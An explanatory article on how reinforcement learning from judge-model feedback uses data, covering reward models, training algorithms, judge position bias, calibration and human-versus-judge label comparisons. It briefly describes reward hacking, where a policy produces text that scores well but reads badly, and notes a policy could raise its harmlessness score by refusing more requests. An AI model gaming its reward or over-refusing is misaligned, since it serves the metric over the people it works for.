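# Data efficiency of reinforcement learning from judge-model feedback for language models

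## Reinforcement learning from a judge model and the kinds of data it uses

Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) trains a language model, called the policy, on feedback from a second language model instead of a person. This second model, called the judge model or judge, compares or scores the policy's answers. RLAIF grew out of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), to which Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, attributes much of ChatGPT's success. It keeps nearly all of RLHF's training procedure, but its labels cost far less. Its data efficiency, meaning how much performance it delivers for a given amount of data, depends on which data one counts, because a single training run uses several kinds.

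RLHF began as an attempt to save human effort. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained simulated robots and Atari players from people's choices between pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long. Such agents need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, which is too much for a person to score in full. The researchers therefore trained a second network to predict the human choices and used that network to compute the reward. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions, which took between 30 minutes and five hours per task.

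The same idea suited language models well. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey by Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), points out that people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one from scratch. But every comparison still needed a person, and human comparisons became the bottleneck. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) replaced some of them with a model's judgments. The model used a short list of written principles to judge which of two answers was less harmful, while human labels were still used for helpfulness. The paper also gave RLAIF its name. According to Lambert's *Synthetic Data & Distillation*, as of 2026 a human preference label costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten, while a label from a strong model costs less than a cent.

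### One prompt through the training cycle

Before the cycle starts, the policy normally goes through two stages of training. In pretraining, it learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text. Then, in supervised fine-tuning (SFT), it learns to reproduce good example answers. For example, the prompt could be a question that Liu and colleagues take from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback: does the model know who the South African president is?

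The policy writes two answers to the prompt. They can be quite different because the policy draws each token at random from its predicted probabilities. Suppose the first answer is just "Jacob Zuma", and the second names Cyril Ramaphosa and advises checking a recent source. (In PRISM, two different models wrote these answers, and a person preferred the second.) The judge receives the prompt, both answers and instructions on what makes an answer good, and picks the second. The two answers and the verdict form a preference pair.

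Next, a reward model learns from the choice. Engineers usually build it from a language model by replacing the final output layer with one that produces a single number, the score $r(x,y)$ for answer $y$ to prompt $x$. The Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 formula for paired comparisons, connects scores to choices. It gives the probability that answer $y_1$ beats answer $y_2$ as

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

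If the reward model gives the Ramaphosa answer 1.2 and the Zuma answer 0.4, the gap is 0.8 and the predicted probability that the Ramaphosa answer wins is about 0.69. Equal scores would give a probability of 0.5. The prediction depends only on the gap, so adding 100 to both scores would not change it, and a score of 1.2 has no meaning by itself.

Training adjusts the reward model's parameters $\theta$ to make the observed choices as probable as possible. With $y_w$ for the winning answer and $y_l$ for the losing one, the loss is

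$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_w) - r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big].$$

The loss for the pair above is about 0.37. If the judge had picked Zuma, it would have been about 1.17, and the correction would have been stronger. Some judges return a probability instead of a bare choice. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024) trained the reward model on the judge's probabilities of outputting "1" or "2". If the judge in the example were only 60% in favour of Ramaphosa, the loss would be lowest at a gap of about 0.41, and training would pull the two scores closer together, whereas a bare choice would push them further apart.

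Once the reward model has learned from many such pairs, the judge's work is over in the standard version of the method. The policy writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and an update makes high-scoring answers more likely. The quantity to maximise is reward minus a penalty:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\Big].$$

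Here $\pi$ is the policy and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen reference model, typically the policy after supervised fine-tuning. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over the policy's own answers. An answer twice as likely under the policy as under the reference model contributes $\log 2$, or about 0.69. With $\beta = 0.05$, the setting in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024), the penalty lowers that answer's reward by about 0.035.

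The penalty is used because the reward model is an imperfect measure of answer quality. A policy trained against the reward model for long enough can produce text that scores well but reads badly, which researchers call over-optimisation or reward hacking. There is little agreement on how strong the penalty should be. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) used a coefficient of 0.001. Many developers of reasoning models have since dropped the penalty, which Lambert links to longer training runs and to rewards that are harder to exploit, such as a check that a mathematical answer is correct. A reward model that imitates a judge does not verify answers in this way, so the original reason for the penalty arguably still applies.

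### How the policy uses the signal

The objective does not specify how to compute the update. Most of the reinforcement learning algorithms in use multiply the direction of parameter change that makes an answer more likely by the advantage, a number that measures how much better that answer was than expected. They differ mainly in how they estimate the advantage and how far they let the policy move in one step.

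REINFORCE subtracts a baseline, such as the average reward, from each answer's reward and raises or lowers the answer's probability in proportion to the difference. Lee and colleagues used this algorithm with a second network that learned the baseline.

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) takes several update steps on the same batch of answers. Once a token's probability has shifted by more than a set margin, often 20%, PPO removes the incentive to shift it further. It normally needs an extra model, the value model, to predict the reward from each point in the answer.

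Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) does not use a value model. It samples from the policy a group of answers to each prompt, subtracts the group's mean reward from each answer's reward, and usually divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips both the reward model and the reinforcement learning loop. It trains the policy on stored preference pairs with the Bradley-Terry loss given above, replacing the score $r(x,y)$ with $\beta \log\big(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$.

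These choices directly affect data use. The GRPO runs in *Right in the Right Way* (2026), which used checkable rewards rather than a judge, sampled eight answers to each of 128 prompts per update and discarded all 1,024 answers after one step. The PPO settings in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* make four passes over each batch of 512. Basic DPO samples no answers during training.

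### Five quantities that go by the name of data

The cycle described above uses at least five things that can be counted, and two training runs show how much these counts can differ. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes the first, in which OpenAI trained InstructGPT on human rankings. In the second, Lee and colleagues trained a small model to summarise Reddit posts, with a larger model as judge.

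| Quantity | What counts as one | InstructGPT | Lee and colleagues, summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | One input to the policy | 31,000 for reinforcement learning | About 117,000 posts |
| Human labels | One human verdict on a set of answers | 33,000 rankings of four to nine answers | None for the reward model |
| Judge labels | One verdict by the judge on a pair | None | Up to 92,000 |
| Sampled answers | One complete output during reinforcement learning | About 256,000 | About 935,000 |
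| Judge calls | One query to the judge | None | At least two per pair, so up to 184,000 or more |

The figure of 935,000 assumes that the policy wrote one summary per post on each of its eight passes through the posts.

Prompts are usually the easiest of these to obtain, since a prompt for reinforcement learning needs no label. OpenAI took InstructGPT's prompts from customers' requests and kept them in a separate dataset. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reused the prompts from its existing comparison data, without the answers. Prompts can also be used more than once. An earlier OpenAI summarisation project sampled a million answers from a dataset of 116,722 prompts, so each prompt was used eight or nine times, according to *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*.

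A count of human preference pairs can overstate the evidence behind a reward model many times over. Ranking four answers produces six pairs and ranking nine produces 36, so the 33,000 rankings for InstructGPT correspond to between about 200,000 and 1.2 million pairs. Those pairs provide less evidence than the same number of independent ones. When the developers shuffled them together as separate examples, the reward model overfitted within a single pass, meaning that it learned the training pairs too closely and predicted new ones worse. Keeping all pairs from one prompt in the same batch prevented this.

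A method can also depend on human labels when its reported count is zero. Lee and colleagues trained their RLAIF reward models without human preferences, but they chose the wording of the judge's instructions by comparing its verdicts with human ones on samples of 3,000 to 4,000 examples per task. Judge labels are not interchangeable with human labels. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data is noisy with little bias, while synthetic preference data has little noise and a strong bias. Averaging over more labels reduces noise but not a bias that all the labels share, so ten thousand more verdicts from the same judge may add less than one would expect from their number.

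There are more judge calls than judge labels when one label takes more than one query. The judge in the summarisation experiment compared every pair twice, with the order reversed the second time, because models tend to favour an answer for its position. If the judge writes out its reasoning in one call and uses it to choose an answer in another, the number of calls doubles again.

Most methods that reduce one of these quantities increase another. The reward model is the clearest example. Christiano and colleagues used one to cut human feedback to under 1% of interactions, but the agents still had to go through all the interactions. Likewise, in the summarisation experiment, a reward model trained on at most 92,000 judge labels scored some 935,000 answers. Using the judge's own score as the reward would have required no stored labels, but about 935,000 judge calls over a run of the same length.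 GRPO removes the value model but has the policy write several answers to every prompt. DPO avoids sampling answers but learns only from answers collected beforehand.

A claim that one method is "twice as data-efficient" as another is therefore of little use without a unit. One also cannot add the five counts together, because their prices differ widely and keep changing. If a human label costs a dollar and a judge label costs a cent, a method that uses fifty extra judge labels to avoid one human label saves fifty cents. But if a laboratory already has its human labels and uses a large judge to train a small policy, judge calls may well be its main expense, and a method that needs fewer of them could be worth having even if it wastes sampled answers.

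### Elicitation, and why few examples can be enough

Some of the label counts in this field look implausibly small for the behaviour they produce. A choice between two answers carries at most one bit of information, so 92,000 choices carry less than 12 kilobytes. That is far too little to teach a model English, let alone how to summarise a text, so the model must have had most of the trained policy's abilities beforehand.

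Elicitation means getting a model to show a behaviour or ability that it already has. Lambert gives a simple illustration. The base version of Llama 3.1 405B was given the text "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It continued with George W. Bush, then went on to the governor of Florida, an executive order, an internet gambling law and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which was trained further from that base, named Bush, gave the dates of his two terms, and stopped. The model already had the fact before the extra training, but it had to learn to treat the text as a question and answer it. Examples on any subject teach this same change, so a modest number of them can shift the model's behaviour on prompts that none of them covered.

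The influential 2023 paper *LIMA* turned this observation into the "superficial alignment hypothesis", which holds that a model acquires nearly all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that later training mostly teaches it which style and format to use. On this view, a rather small set of examples should suffice for later training. Lambert accepts that a few thousand examples can change a model substantially and raise its results on chat benchmarks. He rejects the larger conclusion because such gains do not always carry over to harder abilities, and because reinforcement learning on mathematics problems can lead base models to produce long chains of reasoning and score higher on a range of reasoning tests. In his view, elicitation describes light training well, such as training that specialises a model, but poorly describes the compute-intensive training behind the leading models.

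Reinforcement learning can only strengthen answers that the policy has written, which suggests that the policy's existing ability limits what it can learn. If all eight answers in a GRPO group earn the same reward, each equals the group's average, so every advantage is zero and the prompt contributes nothing to the update. Developers of reasoning models have responded by filtering their training problems in advance, often keeping only those that the starting model solves between 20% and 80% of the time. A judge that grades on a scale will seldom produce exact ties, but a similar problem remains. The judge can pick out a good answer for the update to reinforce if the policy writes one in ten, but if the policy never writes one, the judge can only rank bad answers against each other, and more labels on those answers will not by themselves supply the missing ability.

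## How a judge model produces a preference label

The judge is usually a general-purpose language model with no specific training in labelling. Its labels therefore depend on the wording of the prompt, the order of the two answers and how engineers turn its output into a number. These factors affect data efficiency because labels are less useful when they often differ from people's preferences.

### From prompt to soft label

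Lee and colleagues assembled the judge's prompt from up to four parts. A preamble introduced the task. A few solved examples could follow, each with two answers and the number of the better one. The prompt then gave the source text and the two new answers. It ended with an unfinished line, such as "Preferred Summary=", which a language model will naturally complete with a 1 or a 2.

The short preamble for summaries described the judge as an expert rater and instructed it to choose the better summary. The detailed preamble first defined coherence, accuracy, coverage and overall quality, much as instructions for human raters do. For harmlessness, the judge had to choose the more harmful answer, so the training label marked the other answer as preferred.

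If the judge reasons in a separate call first, the prompt for that call ends by asking the judge to explain which answer is better. The next call contains the original prompt, the judge's explanation and the unfinished line.

The judge does not have to write out its verdict. At the unfinished line it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and engineers read off the log-probabilities $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ of the tokens "1" and "2". The softmax function rescales the two so that they add up to one:

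$$P(1) = \frac{e^{\ell_1}}{e^{\ell_1}+e^{\ell_2}}, \qquad P(2) = 1 - P(1).$$

In the earlier example about the South African president, with the Zuma answer first and the Ramaphosa answer second, the judge might give "1" a probability of 0.18 and "2" a probability of 0.72, with the remaining 0.10 spread over other tokens. Dividing the first two probabilities by their sum, 0.90, gives 0.20 and 0.80. This pair is a soft label, whereas a hard label would record only that the second answer won.

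Soft labels are useful because a judge's least confident verdicts are also its least stable. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) added irrelevant cues to pairs of answers, such as a note that most people preferred one of them. In most of their tests, 30% of the verdicts given with a probability below 0.6 flipped, compared with 3% of those above 0.9. Hard labels would give both kinds of verdict the same weight in training.

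This advantage depends on calibration, meaning that verdicts with a probability of 0.8 should be right about 80% of the time. Calibration varied widely among the judges that Lukassen and colleagues tested. Solar Decide gave its verdicts an average probability of 0.9 but was right in 67% of cases. Soft labels from such a judge are little better than hard ones.

Many commercial judges do not offer soft labels. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) compared 21 judges from nine providers in *Reliability without Validity*, but had to leave out calibration because most of the providers did not expose token probabilities. Typed decision models, a new kind of product in 2026, return a probability for each allowed option and generate no text. Most are language models fine-tuned for this purpose. The eight that Lukassen and colleagues tested cost between 2 and 20 cents per thousand judgments, while five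 ordinary judges of 2026, which also wrote explanations, cost between 31 cents and about seven dollars.

### Position bias and the second call

If we put the Ramaphosa answer first and ask again, the judge might give "1" a probability of 0.36 and "2" a probability of 0.54. After rescaling, the Ramaphosa answer would get 0.40, half of what it got before. The judge would have shown position bias by picking the second answer both times.

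The usual remedy is to average the labels from both orders, which here gives 0.60 for Ramaphosa. Soft labels preserve this weak preference, whereas the two hard labels would have cancelled out.

In experiments by Lee and colleagues with Google's PaLM 2 models, the large judge picked the same position even after the two answers were swapped for 18% of the pairs, the small judge for 21% and the extra-small judge for 56%. In these cases, the verdict depended on the order of the answers rather than their content. The large judge nearly always chose whichever answer came first, while the two smaller judges nearly always chose the second.

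Newer judges are much less sensitive to order, at least on some data. Lukassen and colleagues measured how many more verdicts per hundred changed when they swapped the order than when they sent the same prompt again. The difference was 37 for one judge from 2024 and 21 for another, but at most 6 for five judges from 2026. All eight typed decision models still had a clear position bias, with differences of up to 24, although the prompt told them to ignore the order. Five of the eight are fine-tuned versions of ordinary language models, so fine-tuning for decisions may have brought the bias back. However, the experiment could not separate this from other causes, such as the missing explanation.

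A judge model that shows little position bias on one dataset may show much more on another. On MT-Bench, a set of chat answers with human verdicts, Norman and colleagues found that Claude Haiku 4.5 chose one position about 54% of the time. On SummEval, a set of summaries, *BayesJudge* (2026) reports 908 pairs on which the same model's verdicts conflicted when the order was swapped. The model chose whichever summary came second in 794 of these pairs, and whichever came first in one.

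How similar the two answers are in quality may explain part of this difference. According to the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), position bias is strongest when they are close. This is a problem for RLAIF, where both answers often come from the same policy.

A simple model leads to the same expectation. Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *DIAL*, add a position term $b$ to the Bradley-Terry formula:

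$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = s_i - s_j + a\,b.$$

Here $p$ is the probability that the judge prefers answer $i$ to answer $j$, $s_i$ and $s_j$ are the judge's underlying scores for the two answers, and $a$ is $+1$ if $i$ comes first and $-1$ if it comes second. A positive $b$ favours the first position. The order decides which answer is more likely to win only if $|s_i - s_j| < |b|$, so position bias most affects pairs with similar scores.

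Under the model, averaging the two probabilities is also slightly wrong. In the example, the log-odds for Ramaphosa are 1.39 in the first order and −0.41 in the second. The position term cancels in their mean, 0.49, which corresponds to a probability of 0.62, while averaging the probabilities gives 0.60. The error grows with the bias. For a score gap of 0.8 and a $b$ of 2, the two orders give 0.94 and 0.23, which average 0.59, while the probability without position bias is 0.69. Averaging the probabilities therefore understates a strongly biased judge's confidence. Averaging the log-odds would avoid this if the model is right and the judge supplies probabilities. Cai and colleagues instead estimate the scores and the position term together, which also works with hard verdicts.

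Their method can estimate the bias without judging every pair in both orders. Suppose a judge compares three answers in a circle, with A shown before B, B before C and C before A. The three score gaps must add up to zero, so the three log-odds add up to $3b$. A project with only two answers per prompt has no such circles, but their method uses one $b$ for all of a judge's verdicts. The project could therefore judge a sample of the pairs in both orders to estimate $b$, then correct the rest. How well that would work depends on whether the bias is constant across prompts, and the results for Claude Haiku 4.5 give some reason to doubt that it is.

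It is also unclear how much the second call improves accuracy. Lukassen and colleagues found that asking in both orders changed the accuracy of the typed decision models by between −0.2 and +3.8 percentage points. When order hardly affects a judge's labels, it may be more useful to spend the second call on labeling a new pair.

### What raised agreement in the early experiments

Lee and colleagues ran their labelling experiments in 2023 with models that are long out of date, but few studies have varied the prompt as systematically. The table shows how often the large judge chose the same answer as the human rater on 3,000 to 4,000 examples per task.

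| Prompt | Summaries | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short preamble | 76.1% | 67.8% | 69.4% |
| Short preamble, two examples | 75.7% | 66.8% | 72.1% |
| Short preamble, reasoning | 77.5% | 69.1% | 70.6% |
| Detailed preamble | 77.4% | 67.6% | 70.1% |
| Detailed preamble, eight examples | 69.8% | not tested | not tested |
| Detailed preamble, reasoning | 78.0% | 67.8% | 70.1% |

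No prompt was best on all three tasks, and the best prompt for each task beat the plain prompt by less than three points. Reasoning consistently helped on summaries. Detailed instructions also helped there, perhaps because a good summary is harder to define than a helpful answer. Solved examples improved only the harmlessness labels, and using eight of them lowered the score on summaries by more than seven points. The researchers suggested that the judge could already handle the other two tasks and that the examples were a distraction.

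Examples matter more when the judge has no other information about what the user wants. *Reward Design with Language Models* (Kwon, Xie and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-3 to reward an agent in the Ultimatum Game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the split. Each simulated user had a private threshold, such as rejecting any share below 30%. One example with a short explanation was enough for GPT-3 to label new proposals accurately. Removing the explanation lowered accuracy by about 32 percentage points on average. A short explanation can therefore be an efficient use of human effort, although the rule in this game was far simpler than most people's criteria for a good answer.

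The judge's size affected agreement more than the prompt did. On summaries, the large judge agreed with people 78.0% of the time, the small one 73.8% and the extra-small one 62.7%. When Lee and colleagues had the large judge generate 16 explanations per order instead of one and averaged the resulting labels, agreement fell to between 72.8% and 76.2%, depending on how randomly the judge sampled its text.

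Human raters of the same summary dataset agree with each other 73% to 77% of the time. The judge's 78% probably overstates how well it compares with them, because the researchers kept only summary pairs on which the human rater had been confident, and such pairs tend to be easier. They also picked the best prompt using the same examples on which they reported its agreement.

Small gains in agreement with human preferences may still improve the trained policy. Lee and colleagues trained one policy on labels from the plain prompt (76.1% agreement) and another on labels from the best prompt (78.0%). Human raters preferred the second policy's summaries 59% of the time, or 55% after a correction for length. The reward model behind the second policy nevertheless agreed with held-out human preferences less often than the other reward model, 74.2% against 77.9%. A comparison of only two policies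 is weak evidence about how label quality affects the trained policy.

### How accurate judges are now

A judge's measured accuracy depends on what the benchmark counts as correct. Norman and colleagues tested 21 judges, the newest from March 2026, on three benchmarks. MT-Bench records which chat answer people preferred. JudgeBench contains pairs in which one answer is objectively correct, for example in mathematics or coding. RewardBench contains pairs with a known better answer. The table shows, for some of the judges, the share of verdicts that matched the benchmark's labels.

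| Judge | Released | MT-Bench | JudgeBench | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 83.2% | 66.7% | 88.3% |
| Qwen 3 8B | April 2025 | 81.0% | 64.5% | 82.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | October 2025 | 83.2% | 83.1% | 93.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 84.8% | 95.6% | 94.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 84.9% | 96.4% | 95.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 83.6% | 81.2% | 94.0% |

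Between GPT-4o and Gemini 3.1 Pro, judge accuracy rose by 30 points on JudgeBench, which tests whether a judge can spot a wrong answer, but by less than two on MT-Bench, which tests whether it can predict which of two answers a person will like. Lukassen and colleagues found something similar in October 2026 with newer models. On a set of ordinary user questions, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash agreed with the dataset's label 80% of the time, and GPT-6.1 Sol agreed 76% of the time. Some of the disagreement must come from the labels, since the rejected answer in such datasets is sometimes as good as the chosen one.

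Norman and colleagues warn that raw agreement overstates a judge's ability, because two raters who guess will sometimes agree. Cohen's κ corrects for this, with 0 meaning agreement at chance level and 1 meaning perfect agreement. On MT-Bench, the best judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had a κ of only 0.51. But chance explains less of the gap between 85% agreement and this κ than the paper suggests. With three possible verdicts (either answer or a tie) and a chance level of one third, 85% agreement would give a κ of about 0.77. The 85% excludes pairs that people had called ties, and the κ of 0.51 probably includes them, so much of the gap may reflect judges' difficulty recognising ties.

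Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) designed *RewardBench 2* to be harder than older benchmarks, where scores were nearing the maximum. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) reports that the top reward models had passed 95% on the original RewardBench. The new version has 1,865 prompts, most of them unpublished questions from real users. In most of its six domains, a model must pick the one good answer out of four, so guessing scores 25%. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 79.5% on average and Claude Opus 4 scored 76.5%. These scores are not comparable with agreement rates on pairs, because a judge that gets each of three independent comparisons right 93% of the time will find the best of four answers only about 80% of the time.

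Skywork-Reward-V2, a trained reward model with 8 billion parameters, had the highest average score, 84.1%, ahead of every general-purpose judge. In mathematics it scored 77.6%, against 89.8% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. On precise instructions, such as answering without the letter "u", it scored 66.3%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 61.9% and Claude Opus 4 41.9%. The average score is therefore a poor guide for a project that trains a policy to follow such instructions. A high score also does not ensure good training. Malik and colleagues found that results could drop sharply when the reward model and the policy came from different model families.

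A judge's accuracy can also fall sharply when the style of the answers changes. When Lukassen and colleagues rewrote the better answer in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone, the accuracy of a typical typed decision model fell from 99% to 42%. Ordinary judges of 2026 were similarly sensitive to tone. The rewriting may also have made the answers less clear, so the models may have been right to reject some of them. Still, a policy's style shifts during training, so a judge that was accurate on the first answers may be less accurate on later ones.

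### Reading the preference from inside the judge

When a judge gives a wrong verdict, its internal computations may still contain enough information to find the right one. Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026), in *Opening LLM Judges*, tested this on 50 judges with open weights. They trained a probe, which is a small classifier, to predict the human label from the judge's activations, the numbers that each layer computes on the way to the output. The judge itself stays unchanged.

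In the researchers' simplest probe, the judge reads the pair in both orders. At the point where the verdict would appear, they apply the model's own output layer to each layer's activations, which gives a provisional verdict per layer. They average these verdicts over the two orders, then fit a logistic regression to learn how much weight to give each layer. For a judge with 40 layers, the probe has 41 parameters, so it can learn from few labels.

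In the adversarial part of LLMBar, the answer that looks better is the worse one. The judges' verdicts there matched the human label 45.6% of the time, averaged over both answer orders, which is worse than guessing. A somewhat richer probe of the judges' activations reached 84.6%, but the shorter answer is usually right on this benchmark, and a rule based on length alone gets about 80%. After the researchers removed the influence of length and other surface features, the probe still reached 68.6%, against 50.7% for a control with shuffled labels. The activations therefore contained information about quality that the verdicts did not reflect, though less than the 84.6% figure suggests.

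With 256 human labels per benchmark, the simple probe averaged 68.2% over six judges and four benchmarks, compared with 56.8% for the judges' own verdicts. Averaging the verdicts over both answer orders gave 60.0%, and prompting the judge to ignore length and position gave 61.7%. Almost all the probe's gain came from LLMBar and RewardBench 2, where length predicts the right answer. On JudgeBench and on human votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing chatbots, the probe had no advantage over order averaging or the prompt.

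Mukherjee and Sitaram also used the probe to label preference pairs for DPO. On LLMBar, a policy with 1.5 billion parameters agreed with held-out human labels 46.3% of the time after training on the judge's verdicts, 78.7% after training on the probe's labels and 82.5% after training on human labels. The test had only 80 pairs, and the policy may have learned in part that short answers win. On RewardBench 2, the probe's labels beat the verdicts by much less, 92.9% to 90.0% with 256 pairs and 93.4% to 92.3% with all 1,387. Training on the probe's labels for 256 pairs was slightly better than training on the verdicts for all 1,387, but differences of a point or less could easily be noise.

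The method currently offers little for ordinary RLAIF. On Anthropic's comparisons of helpful and harmless answers, the kind of data that Lee and colleagues used for dialogue, the simple probe matched 56.3% of the human labels, while averaging over both answer orders matched 58.2%. The probe also failed when the researchers moved it from one benchmark to another without new labels, and it requires access to the judge's activations, which closed models do not provide. A team with 256 labels and an open judge could fine-tune the judge instead. In a comparison over four judges and three benchmarks, light fine-tuning reached 72.4% and the probe reached 63.4%. Mukherjee and Sitaram recommend first checking how well a classifier that uses only answer length predicts the human labels. If it is right less than about 75% of the time, they consider averaging over both orders enough.

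### How many human labels it takes to check a judge

Since agreement varies so much with the task, a team that wants to rely on a judge has to measure it on its own data, and this takes human labels. If a judge agrees with people on a share $p$ of $n$ randomly chosen pairs, the 95% margin of error is about

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

At 78% agreement, 100 labels give a margin of about 8 percentage points, so the true figure could be from 70% to 86%. With 1,000 labels the margin is 2.6 points, and with 3,500, about the number Lee and colleagues had per task, it is 1.4 points. Halving the margin takes four times as many labels. About 260 labels give a margin of 5 points, which is usually enough to reject a poor judge.

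Choosing between two prompts takes more labels, because the differences are smaller. On summaries, the agreement rate is 76.1% for the plain prompt and 78.0% for the best one. If the team tests each prompt on its own 3,500 pairs, the margin of error for the difference is about 2.0 points, so the 1.9-point gap could be chance. If it tests both on the same 3,500 pairs, only the pairs where the judge is right with exactly one of the prompts affect the difference. If these make up 10% of the pairs, the margin falls to about 1.0 point and the gap is unlikely to be chance, with half the human labels. A gap of 0.5 points, like the one between the two best prompts for summaries, would still be uncertain.

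Asking the judge the same question repeatedly cannot replace human labels. Norman and colleagues found that Qwen 3 8B gave nearly identical verdicts each time (a reliability of 0.99 out of 1), yet it chose the response in one of the two positions about 69% of the time. Swapping the order of the responses would have revealed this without human labels, but neither repetition nor swapping shows whether the judge's verdicts match people's preferences.

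Human disagreement also limits what the check can show. Suppose every person picks the truly better answer with the same probability $h$, independently of everyone else. Two people then agree with probability $h^2 + (1-h)^2$. If that is 75%, $h$ is about 0.85, so even a perfect judge would match a single person's label only 85% of the time. A judge with 78% agreement would be right on about 90% of the pairs. These numbers are only a rough guide, because real errors cluster on close pairs, where there may be no better answer. Using the majority verdict of several people raises the agreement a perfect judge could reach, but it makes every pair more expensive to label.

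Judge labels can also reduce the number of human labels needed. Cai and colleagues collected more than 410,000 verdicts from 21 judges and looked for the few patterns of preference that the judges shared or systematically disagreed about. Human labels are then needed only to weight these patterns. In their analysis, the expected error from $n$ human comparisons of $N$ items is about $(N-1)/(2n)$ without the judges and $d/(2n)$ with $d$ patterns. For 21 items and two patterns, the error is ten times smaller, but only if human preferences are a mixture of the judges' patterns. Any mismatch adds a fixed error, which matters little with a few dozen human labels but dominates with many, so the method gives the judges less weight where the human labels contradict them.

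## How many judged pairs a reward model needs

Developers have trained useful reward models on as few as 7,000 preference pairs and as many as 26 million. The number needed depends on how good the policy must be and what kind of mistakes the judge makes. More labels can compensate for random mistakes but not for systematic ones.

### Copying the judge into a smaller model

Distillation means training one model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. Lee and colleagues point out that training a reward model on judge labels is a form of distillation. Their teacher was the large version of PaLM 2, and the student started from the extra-small version. The student learns only the judge's preferences, not its explanations.

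Distillation saves judge calls because it uses the judge only for labelling. Once the reward model exists, a second training run, for example with a different KL penalty, needs no new judge calls. Lee and colleagues note that this makes it practical to use a very large judge.

A reward model trained on a judge's labels can avoid some of the judge's errors. It scores one answer at a time, so it cannot prefer whichever answer comes first. The judge's position errors therefore act more or less like random noise in the training data, and training can average them out. The extra-small judge, which was badly affected by position, agreed with people on 62.7% of summary pairs, while a reward model trained on its labels agreed with them on 66.4%. The test sets were different, but the reward model was probably more accurate than the judge, because the judge's set contained only pairs on which the human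 rater had been confident and should have been easier.

With the large judge, however, the figure drops from 78.0% for the judge to 74.2% for the reward model. Some of that drop may come from the harder test set and some from the student's smaller size.

### Judge labels and human labels in equal numbers

Lee and colleagues trained one reward model on human labels and another on judge labels for the same pairs. They used 92,000 pairs of summaries and over 40,000 pairs for each of two dialogue tasks. They then trained a policy against each reward model, and human raters compared the outputs with those of the baseline, the policy before reinforcement learning.

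| Measure | Human labels (RLHF) | Judge labels (RLAIF) |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries: wins over the baseline | 73% | 71% |
| The same, corrected for length | 61% | 59% |
| Helpful dialogue: wins over the baseline | 64% | 63% |
| The same, corrected for length | 61% | 61% |
| Harmless dialogue: harmless answers (baseline 64%) | 76% | 88% |
| Reward model accuracy, summaries | 79.3% | 74.2% |
| Reward model accuracy, helpfulness | 76.0% | 67.8% |
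| Reward model accuracy, harmlessness | 72.1% | 69.7% |

The differences in win rate on summaries and helpful dialogue are not statistically significant. When raters compared the two trained policies directly, they preferred the RLAIF policy 50% of the time on summaries and 52% on helpful dialogue. The RLAIF policy's lead on harmlessness is significant, but the harmless rate doesn't measure helpfulness, so a policy could score higher by refusing more requests.

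The reward models trained on human labels were more accurate on all three tasks, by up to eight points, but the policies trained with them were no better. The accuracy test somewhat favours these reward models because its labels come from the same source as their training data. Lee and colleagues conclude that accuracy on held-out pairs does not reliably predict how well a reward model will train a policy.

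Judge labels were therefore about as useful as human labels on these tasks. The researchers always used the full dataset, so the experiment does not show how many labels of either kind were necessary. For the summaries, they also trained a reward model on human and judge labels together, but the extra labels brought no visible gain. The resulting policy won 71% of comparisons with the baseline, against 74% for human labels alone in the same test, a difference that could be due to chance.

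The judge labels were far cheaper than human labels. At GPT-4's prices in September 2023, Lee and colleagues estimated 6 cents per judge label, for two calls, each with 830 input tokens and 61 output tokens. They estimated 67 cents for a human label, based on Google Cloud's rate for reading 304 words. Labelling all 92,000 pairs of summaries would have cost about $5,500 with the judge and $62,000 with people. The judge estimate leaves out the separate calls that turn each explanation into a verdict, which would raise it to about 11 cents per label. Judge labels have since become even cheaper relative to human labels, as the figures from Lambert given earlier show.

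### The first scaling experiments

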